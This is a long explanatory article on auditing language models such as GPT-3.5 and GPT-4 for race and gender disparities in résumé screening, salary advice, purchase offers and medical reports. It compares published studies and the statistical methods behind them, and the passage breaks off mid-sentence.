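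These results don't show that GPT-4 is unbiased either. With 1,000 rankings, a test of one group alone would probably detect a drop in that group's true share of first places only if the share fell from 12.5% to about 9.6% or lower. Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have shown a bias. Lerner adds that ChatGPT seemed less biased than human recruiters, because the penalty for names associated with Black people was 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in a large study of employers. However, ChatGPT's penalty may be larger in relative terms. If the 1.5 points are a drop from 12.5%, they are 12% of that rate, while 2.1 points would be only about 9% of the roughly 24% callback rate found in a study of this kind.

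A test of all eight groups at once can also miss a simple pattern. Suppose each of the four groups of men came first 115 times and each of the four groups of women 135 times. The chi-squared total would be 6.4, with a p-value of about 0.5. Yet men would have 460 first places instead of the expected 500, and a test for gender alone would give a p-value of about 0.01. An auditor who cares about gender should plan that test before seeing the data. If she chooses it afterwards because she noticed the pattern, the p-value will be misleadingly low.

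One of Bloomberg's figures is hard to reconcile with Lerner's analysis. Bloomberg reported that Black women's 11% for software engineer was 36% below the best-performing group. That puts the best group at about 17%, or 172 first places, which is more than four standard errors above the 125 expected by chance. Counts like these would give a p-value of roughly 0.004, not 0.47 or 0.17. Bloomberg may have calculated the percentage relative to Black women's rate instead, since 15% is 36% more than 11%, and a best group at 15% would fit Lerner's result for GPT-3.5. The 36% is worth checking against the counts in performance_ranking.csv, in Bloomberg's published data, before citing it.

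Interviewing.io has a commercial interest in employers losing faith in résumé screening, because it runs practice interviews and introduces those who do well to employers, "regardless of how they look on paper". That is a reason for caution about the second half of the article, which argues that ChatGPT is bad at recruiting. It matters less for the re-analysis, which anyone can repeat with Bloomberg's data.

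Neither side's statistics can make up for the small number of cases. Bloomberg used many names, but only one advertisement and eight résumés for each job. Its financial analyst result is strong evidence of how GPT-3.5 ranked those eight résumés for that advertisement, but weaker evidence of how it ranks applicants for financial analyst jobs in general.

### When the format of the question creates the gap

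Bloomberg shuffled the résumés because models often favour a particular position in a list. Shuffling stops this from helping any one group, but the model still favours that position. Suppose a model picks the first résumé in 60% of trials, regardless of the name, and in the rest picks a certain group 20% of the time instead of the 12.5% expected by chance. The group's overall share will be only 15.5%, so the audit will understate how strongly the model reacts to names when it compares candidates.

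The format can also exaggerate a gap. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine openly available models on 620 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Versions of each résumé differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. In one experiment, the models compared a résumé containing this section with the same résumé without it, in both orders. Chen and Xiao variously forbade, allowed or encouraged ties.

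When the models had to pick a winner, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé they saw first. They also favored résumés with the extra section. Résumés whose extra section suggested no background won most often, 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.8 to 63.4% for the five backgrounds. The models Tan and colleagues tested also favored résumés with an added section, whatever it contained. Measured against the Anglo versions, forced choices produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

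When a model is forced to choose one candidate, even a tiny preference can decide the result, and at temperature 0, which Chen and Xiao used, it can decide it every time. With two candidates, each win for one is also a loss for the other, so it changes both sides of the ratio between their win rates. A split of 44 to 56 gives a ratio of 0.79, which already fails the four-fifths rule.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. It is certainly a poor measure of how strongly the models prefer one group. But when the real system has to choose, as an employer does with one vacancy and two finalists, a forced-choice audit measures something that matters to the applicants. An auditor should therefore use the same format as the system she is testing, and also ask for separate scores to see how large the preference is. When Chen and Xiao asked for separate scores, any common difference between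 the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, even though every résumé listed English as its only language, so missed signals do not explain the small differences. Their accuracy was 100% with the most explicit wording, but with the subtlest it ranged from 8.6% to 69% depending on the model. Deleting the languages line, which carried much of the signal in Tan and colleagues' résumés, would therefore not make a résumé anonymous.

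### Averages that hide gaps in single jobs

Bloomberg found that the favoured group changed from job to job. Combining the four jobs would have cancelled out some of those gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the same problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. In a hypothetical example, the tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for the warehouse, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, the overall rate is 60% for both groups, even though the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate in finance is only 0.67.

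In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led team (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a real hiring product. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. An algorithm trained on each employer's existing staff then decided whether to recommend them. The software was not a language model.

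Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

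To flag a position, the researchers required both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together, the test is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A difference is significant if z is at least 1.96, ignoring its sign. For example, if 18 of 40 Black applicants and 240 of 400 white applicants are accepted for a position, the ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.75, but z is only 1.84, so the researchers would not flag the difference. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 5.8.

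Splitting the data by job creates many comparisons, and some will show adverse impact by chance. Correcting for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of the apparent problem there may have been noise. Adverse impact could be more widespread for all groups than the corrected figures suggest, because about 60% of applicants did not give their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did.

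The applicants in this study were real people who played the games differently, so the gaps are not evidence that the algorithm would treat two identical applicants differently, which is what a disparity audit tests. The lesson about averages applies to both methods, so an auditor of a language model should report results for each job, topic or type of question separately before combining them.

### What a gap does not prove

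A gap in an audit does not establish unlawful discrimination. American employment law concerns how employers treat applicants, and a model's answer to an auditor's prompt does not decide anyone's application. Even when a real hiring procedure has an adverse impact, the employer can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish selection ratios, but Gaebler and colleagues note that the law does not require them to do anything further if a ratio shows a disparity.

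An auditor cannot estimate how much harm a model does in use from a gap alone, and also needs to know how many people the system affects and what happens after the model answers. Bloomberg acknowledged that its test simplified the way recruiters work. The gap has little effect if a recruiter reads all eight résumés regardless of the model's ranking, but it determines who gets an interview if the recruiter reads only the top one. When Chen and Xiao asked for a yes/no shortlisting decision, most of their models accepted everyone. A small difference in scores would do no harm in such a system, but it could matter a great deal if an employer took only the highest-scoring applicant.

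Closing the gap would not necessarily make the decisions fairer. A program that ranked applicants at random would have no gap by race or gender, but it would be useless to employers and unfair to the best applicants. In Lerner's second experiment, Interviewing.io gave a GPT-4 snapshot several thousand LinkedIn profiles of software engineers, asked it to score their coding ability, and compared the scores with how the engineers had done in interviews. Those it rated higher passed about 50% of the time and those it rated lower about 45%, which suggests that its scores were close to random. A disparity audit cannot detect this failure, so an employer also needs to test whether the model's scores predict who can do the job.

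## Results for hiring and pay

In published audits of hiring, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants in some tests and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in others. Most of the gaps are small, at about one point on a 100-point score, 1% of a salary, or two or three percentage points in the chance of an interview.

### Scores for the same application under different names

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, took one sample résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant. They put 32 full names on each, four for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. In separate prompts, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for three scores from 1 to 100: an overall rating, how likely it would be to interview the candidate, and how likely it would be to hire them. They ran each combination fifty times, collecting 48,000 scores.

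On the overall rating, white names scored 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. The other two prompts produced no significant difference between races. Women scored 0.3 points lower than men on the interview prompt, with a p-value of 0.052, just short of significance.

Even the racial result is fragile. Three comparisons with each of three prompts make nine tests. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0056, and only the gap for Black names (p = 0.004) remains significant. The 48,000 scores also come from only ten résumés and four names per group.

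Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction when they had models score their altered teaching applications. The models, including GPT-3.5, gave women slightly higher scores than men, and generally gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher scores than white ones. The gaps fell between about −0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, which describes the later version of the study with 11 models, reports that the gaps were often only a few percentage points.

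The pattern persisted each time the researchers changed the test. They removed the interview transcripts and left only the résumés. They told GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and three other models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with gender and race assigned at random. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but Black men scored lower than comparable applicants. At some score cut-offs, these differences would change an applicant's chance of getting the job by 1 to 3 percentage points.

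*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B using first names alone, with more than 750,000 prompts covering 320 names and 40 occupations. The models favored candidates with white women's names for hiring. The salaries they recommended for identical qualifications differed by up to 5% between groups, though the typical difference was smaller.

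### Salary advice

The most detailed results on pay come from Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. In their scenario, Google is hiring a recent graduate as a programme manager in the San Francisco Bay Area, and either the graduate or the hiring manager asks what the opening salary offer should be. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and sent 98,800 prompts to each of four models in June 2024. All 395,200 requests cost $107.60.

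The table gives the average differences in recommended salary. A minus sign in the middle columns means the model recommended less for "she" than for "he".

| Model | "She" minus "he", graduate asks | "She" minus "he", manager asks | Graduate's figure minus manager's |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | −$847 | −$331 | $4,321 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | −$783 | +$339 | $13,369 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | −$1,324 | −$132 | $22,907 |
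| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | −$809 | +$551 | $22,357 |

All four models advised women to ask for about 1% less salary than men. When the manager asked, no difference between "she" and "he" passed the researchers' very strict significance threshold, and the two that came closest favoured women, so an audit using only the employer's side would not have shown the gap.

Whether a graduate stated pronouns often affected the recommendation more than which pronouns they stated. With both GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, adding "My pronouns are she/her" raised the recommendation by about $2,300 compared with leaving the sentence out, and using "he/his" raised it by more than $3,000. A prompt without pronouns is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of gender, because it also lacks a whole sentence that the other prompts include.

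The choice of model affected the advice far more than gender did. GPT-4o advised graduates to ask for about $34,000 more than gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 did. (The paper's text gives the difference as $20,197, but its tables, which are consistent with one another, give $34,028.) At the time, people who used ChatGPT without an account got a GPT-3.5 model, so they would have been told to ask for much less than people who registered or paid.

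Geiger and colleagues also show why averages are better than medians for this kind of data. The models tended to answer in steps of $5,000. GPT-4o's median recommendation to graduates was $5,000 higher for "he" ($140,000) than for "she" ($135,000), but the averages differed by only $809. In other comparisons, the medians were identical even though there was a real difference.

A model can also favour women in hiring and men in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended a lower salary for her. An auditor who tested only hiring or only pay would find bias in only one direction.

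### The same kind of test on later models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with 13 later models on the same task. They took 6,007 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for nearly every one, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave the models one candidate at a time, at temperature 0, and the models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

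GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same decision for both candidates in 94.2% of the pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The gap is the difference between these counts as a share of all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test is the usual way to check such a result, because it uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. If b pairs went one way and c the other:

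chi-squared = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

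Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between 2023 models and later ones, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model from 2023, and they did not test GPT-4. They date GPT-3.5 Turbo to May 2023, which is doubtful because OpenAI released no snapshot that month. OpenAI had shut down the March and June 2023 versions by September 2024, so if the researchers ran their tests after that, they probably used the version from November 2023 or January 2024. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer models is real, but one old model isn't enough to establish how its whole generation behaved.

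Other recent tests also found that women scored higher. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, five models scored women 0.16 points higher on average than men with the same qualifications. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose gap was not statistically significant.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), models had to choose between a man's CV and a woman's, and chose the woman's more often across a range of professions. In January, Rozado extended this test to other decisions in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders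 swapped the second time, so the quality of the documents could not explain the result.

For desirable outcomes, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. Removing the gender field and leaving only the names lowered this to 54.1%. For undesirable outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. Their choices barely differed by ethnicity. Only two of the twelve desirable outcomes, a promotion and a seat on a board, concern jobs, so the 56.4% is weak evidence about hiring.

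### Résumés that models write

Applicants use these models too. In a second experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only a name and asked it to write a résumé for someone applying for a job in the United States. They generated ten résumés for each of the 32 names and compared all 320.

The differences in the résumés were much easier to see than those in the scores. Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's. The model listed Spanish on 65% of the résumés with Hispanic names. It gave 15 of the 80 people with Asian names jobs or education in Asia, and gave nobody with a Black or white name any foreign experience. One Hispanic woman's résumé listed a Green Card. No résumé with a Black name included a job in engineering.

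This experiment shows what the model associated with the names, but few people would ask for a résumé without giving any facts about themselves. Although an applicant would notice an invented degree from Mexico, she might not notice if the model described her real work in weaker terms.

*Automating inequality?* tested both steps by having models write résumés and then screen them. It appeared in PNAS on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Elass (2024) had registered the plan for the experiments two and a half years earlier, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large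 3, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The models more often described women than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still use the wording to correctly classify a résumé as a man's or a woman's 81% of the time.

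The models scored women's résumés about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Some of the gap came from the wording and some from the stated gender itself, because models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the gender.

In a simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations passed the first screening 4.8 percentage points less often than men. A small difference in scores can cause a gap this large if many applicants are near the cut-off. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 90, women's scores are spread the same way but two points lower, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 75. Then 50% of the men get an interview but only 43% of the women.

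When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When only the applicant's name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended more.

Simple instructions were a poor way to correct the bias. Experts quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) say that asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Giving the models more detail about the applicant's education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

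### The results side by side

| Audit | Models | Data | Identity signal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48,000 scores | 32 full names | White names 0.8 to 1.1 points out of 100 higher, with one of three prompts |
| Nghiem and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B | Over 750,000 prompts | 320 first names | White women preferred; salaries differ by up to 5% |
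| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, three others | About 361,000 résumés | Randomly assigned gender and race | Women score higher, Black men lower; 1 to 3 points in the chance of a job |
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, nine others | 6,408 altered applications | Full names, pronouns, other edits | Women and minorities score slightly higher |
| Geiger and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 98,800 prompts per model | Pronouns | Women advised to ask for $783 to $1,324 less; no clear gap when the employer asks |
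| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24,024 pairs for race, 48,048 for gender | Full names | White names 2.1 points ahead, men 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | The same | Full names | From no gap to 3.0 points for Black names and 5.8 for women |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | GPT-4o, four others | 2,976 pairs | Names | Women score 0.16 points higher |
| Rozado | 20 models | About 24,000 choices | Names and a gender field | Women chosen 56.4% of the time |
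| *Automating inequality?* | GPT-5.4, five others | 35,280 résumés | Stated gender; names in a further test | Women score 2.7% lower in the most male occupations, about as much higher in the most female; pay 1.6% lower |

### Why the audits disagree

Comparing candidates produces larger gaps than scoring them separately. Rozado notes that in the CV experiment, the models' preference for women in head-to-head choices nearly vanished when they assessed one CV at a time. A forced choice could explain this by turning a tiny preference into a win. But the format can't explain why the gaps point in different directions, because Armstrong, Gaebler, An, Gao and their colleagues all had the models judge one applicant at a time, and their results still conflict.

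The type of job explains more, at least for gender. In *Automating inequality?*, women were at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in female-dominated ones, so the average across all 98 occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School told SMC España that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. Several older results fit this pattern. Most schoolteachers are women, and women did better in the teaching applications. In the scores from Armstrong and colleagues, women did better than men only in mostly female occupations, and only when the prompt asked about hiring. In Bloomberg's test, GPT-3.5 seldom ranked men first for the HR job.

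Stereotypes about jobs explain the racial results less well. About 86% of American secondary school teachers are white, yet the models gave minority applicants for teaching jobs higher scores, even in a mostly white district. The mix of jobs also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and later models favoured women in the study by Gao and colleagues, since the study used the same postings for every model.

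That study is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but even GPT-3.5 alone gave conflicting results. It favoured minorities and women in the teaching applications, and white people and men in the entry-level postings. The researchers may have used different snapshots. They also gave the model a real résumé and usually an interview transcript for the teaching applications, but only a short invented profile for the entry-level postings. Running both sets of applications through the same snapshot would show whether the snapshots explain the conflict, but this is no longer possible through OpenAI's standard API.

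Some of the conflict may come from reporting race and gender separately. Suppose a model gives these average scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 72 |
| Black | 68 | 72 |

In an invented example, a model shows no racial gap for women's names and a two-point gap for men's names. An auditor who tested only women's names would miss the gap, and one who averaged over both would report one point, which describes neither group. An and colleagues found a similar pattern. An audit should therefore report results for every combination of race and gender, as long as each has enough names for a reliable estimate.

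Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that the gaps in favour of women and minorities come from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and try to correct its biases. On this view, the model first learns prejudices from its training text, and post-training then overcorrects them. Gao and colleagues suggest the same cause for their reversal. They note that the models' gaps by race and gender tend to go together, as one would expect if a single kind of training shifted both.

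The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Newer models differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo in their training text, size and design as well as in their post-training. Post-training can't have removed every older stereotype, since the six models in *Automating inequality?* still marked women down in male-dominated jobs. A better test would be to give one model the same prompts before and after post-training. OpenAI never released GPT-3.5 Turbo without post-training, but Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B both with and without it. That model had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the study by Gao and colleagues.

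### How the gaps compare with those of human employers

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, human employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white-sounding names 3.2 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues give that study's within-employer gap as 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.1 points falls between these two figures. Most of the later models' gaps by race are smaller than either figure, and they favour Black names.

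A gap in percentage points can be misleading on its own. The employers in Boston and Chicago called back so few applicants that a 3.2-point gap meant a selection ratio of 0.67. If a model recommended 90% of white applicants and 86.8% of Black applicants, the same gap would mean a ratio of 0.96.

Carrasco Farré told SMC España that the 1.6% pay difference is far below the real gap between men's and women's earnings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the real gap also reflects differences in occupation and hours, while the models' advice was for applicants with the same qualifications. A difference of 1% or 2% for the same person in the same job still affects earnings, and later raises may build on it.

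Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes research on embedding models, which convert texts to lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The research did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. White-associated names were ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. The 85.1% is the share of tests that favoured white names by any significant margin, not the share of places that went to white applicants, so it can't be compared with a callback gap of two or three points.

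A model's gap may do more harm than an employer's, even if it is no larger, when many employers use the same model. An applicant rejected by a biased recruiter can apply to another company, where the recruiter may not share that bias. If both companies screen with the same model and similar prompts, she is likely to face the same bias at both.

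## Results for advice, medicine and written text

Outside hiring, auditors have asked these models for purchase offers, election forecasts, medical reports, pain ratings and stories. In the tests of advice, the disparities range from no measurable gap to a factor of almost four, depending largely on how much information the prompt includes besides the name.

### Advice about a named person

*What's in a Name?* uses 42 prompts, three versions for each of 14 situations: buying a bicycle, a car or a house, winning a chess match, three elections, four sports rankings and three job offers. The first version gives little more than the name. The second adds a description, such as the car's make, model and year. The third also adds an anchor, a number directly relevant to the answer, such as the car's value in a price guide.

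The table gives some of the averages that Salinas and colleagues report for GPT-4. The purchase figures are the opening offers GPT-4 suggested to the buyer, and the names are the sellers'.

| Question | Details given | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Name only | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| | Description | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| | Value of $500 added | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
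| Car | Name only | $19,165 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $16,444 |
| | Description | $8,408 | $7,990 | $8,149 | $8,202 |
| | Value of $15,000 added | $12,475 | $12,447 | $12,258 | $12,372 |
| House | Name only | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| | Description | $296,336 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $280,685 |
| | Value of $500,000 added | $449,750 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,450 |
| Lawyer's salary | Name only | $82,485 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $79,375 |
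| | Experience | $71,715 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $64,370 |
| | Previous salary of $128,000 added | $128,785 | $129,460 | $129,195 | $129,730 |

The bicycle result is mostly a gap between white men and everyone else, though it is usually quoted as a racial gap. White women's names received slightly lower offers than Black men's. The racial gap is $140 among men and $20 among women.

Adding a description shrank the gaps for the bicycle and the car but created one for the house. With only a name, the offers to Black and white sellers were about the same on average. When the prompt also gave the size, age and city of the house, GPT-4 suggested about $27,000 less for Black sellers. In some replies it said it assumed the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot, although the prompt gave no neighbourhood. Adding the lawyer's experience also widened the gap between white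 men and Black women, from about $3,100 to $7,300.

To combine questions measured in dollars, percentages and ranks, the researchers standardised the answers and averaged them for each name. Black women's names had by far the worst results, and the pattern held across names rather than coming from one or two outliers. The researchers left out the sports questions because they had designed them to bring out stereotypes favouring Black athletes. In basketball, GPT-4 ranked Black players higher when it had a description of their skills, at about 16th on average compared with 22nd for white players.

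Some results differed from the average. Given only a name, GPT-4 suggested about $1,300 more for Black software developers than for white ones. In the chess question, a description of the player's skill produced a gender gap, with men given an 85% chance of winning and women 79%, but Black players were given a slightly higher chance than white players.

Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar results with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three models from other companies, though the models agreed more on the overall pattern than on single questions. When the prompt gave no details about the house, GPT-3.5 suggested about $18,500 less for Black sellers, while GPT-4 had no clear racial gap. For the bicycle, the gap between white men and Black women was much smaller with GPT-4o, the later model, than with GPT-4 ($53 compared with $165). GPT-4o's racial gap for the car was about the same as GPT-4's,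 and it offered Black software developers $3,200 less than white ones.

### Why a number closes the gap

The chess question gives the clearest explanation. Its anchor is a pair of Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength: 1800 for the named player and 1600 for the opponent. The rating system has a formula for the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((1600 − 1800) / 400)) ≈ 0.76

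GPT-4's average answer was 0.76 for all four groups. The formula does not use a name, so a model that follows it does not need one. GPT-3.5 answered 0.68 or 0.69, so it probably did not apply the formula, but its answers also hardly varied by group.

The other anchors seem to work much the same way. In the sports questions, the prompt said that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, and GPT-4 answered 45th every time. For the house, its answers averaged almost exactly 10% below the stated value, a reduction that requires no guess about where the seller lives. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports plainer copying in a pilot with four openly available models. Each model had to assess a patient's true pain from a case that stated the patient's own rating. Two models repeated that rating every time, and the others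 did so in 83% and 61% of replies.

An anchor may not reduce disparities if it leaves more to judgement. For a city council election in Chicago, GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates alike about a 43% chance of winning. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the chance rose to 45% for Black candidates and 52% for white ones. No standard formula converts campaign money into a probability, so the model still had to estimate how much the money improved the candidate's chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of anchor left a gap of no more than one percentage point in the elections for mayor and senator.

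The anchors also did not remove every gap in the purchases. With the car's value in the prompt, GPT-4 still suggested $146 more for white sellers than for Black sellers. This gap is only about 1% of the price, but it is larger than chance would explain and larger than the $24 gap when the prompt gave the car's model and year without a value.

An anchor is a fair remedy only if the number itself is fair. When the prompt stated that a lawyer had earned $128,000, GPT-4 suggested about $129,000 for everyone. If her last employer had underpaid her, an offer based on that salary would underpay her too, and an audit that gave every applicant the same previous salary would find no gap. An anchor can also make the advice useless by replacing the judgement the user wanted. GPT-4 treated the athletes equally by ranking them all 45th, however the prompt described their skills.

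A developer building a product on a language model can still use the finding. A car marketplace, for example, could look up each car's value and put it in the prompt. But the developer should then swap names again to check the result, since the house and council questions show that extra information can create gaps as well as close them. An auditor also needs to know how much detail real users give. People who ask what to offer for a car usually say which car it is, so prompts with only a name probably overstate the gaps most buyers would see.

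### Medical reports by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

Zack and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, diagnosing patients, planning treatment and assessing patients. Young and Matthews write that Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4's cases relied on stereotypes and did not reflect the real mix of patients with each condition. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups than for patients of European descent.

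These results involve different kinds of harm. A medical student who learns from stereotyped cases may fail to consider a disease in patients who don't fit the stereotype, even though the model hasn't treated any patient differently. Only the imaging result compares how the model treats patients from different groups, as a disparity audit does.

*Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The researchers took 200 patients from published case reports and had the models remove any mention of race, insert one of four races, and complete a clinical report for each version. The report included a diagnosis, a treatment plan, and the expected cost without insurance and length of hospital stay. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted a higher cost or a longer stay for the white version of a patient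 than for another version.

| White patient compared with | Higher cost for the white patient | Longer stay for the white patient |
|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Hispanic patient | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Asian patient | 60.5% | 63.5% |

These percentages are shares of patients, so they don't measure how large the differences in dollars or days were. If race made no difference, each figure should be near 50%, and with 200 patients it would usually fall between about 43% and 57%. The results for Hispanic patients are therefore borderline. Only the two comparisons with Asian patients would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

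It is also unclear whether a higher predicted cost is good for the patient. Yang and colleagues connect it with better treatment, and they note that real health spending per person in the United States follows the same order, from white to Black to Hispanic to Asian. Cost predictions based on such statistics may be correct, but recommending worse treatment because of race would be much more serious. The researchers found clearly better treatment for white patients in 11 of the 200 cases, including one type of case in which the model recommended surgery for white cancer patients and conservative care for Black ones.

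They also found 21 cases with marked differences in diagnosis and 16 with biased changes to the patient's background. For the same condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo could diagnose HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a white patient. It also added a safari trip to South Africa, which was not in the original case, to the backgrounds of some Black men. However, the researchers generated these reports at a high temperature, so some of the differences in diagnosis would also appear between two reports for the same race.

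In a separate test, the models had to predict whether patients lived or died, based on their condition and treatment. All 183 patients had died after treatment. GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted death for 56.5% of white patients, 58.8% of Asian patients, 59.7% of Hispanic patients and 62.3% of Black patients. It was therefore most accurate for Black patients and most often wrongly predicted survival for white patients. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the lower figure for white patients as part of the model's preference for them.

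GPT-4 predicted more balanced costs than GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it still tended to predict longer stays for white patients. It also committed itself less often:

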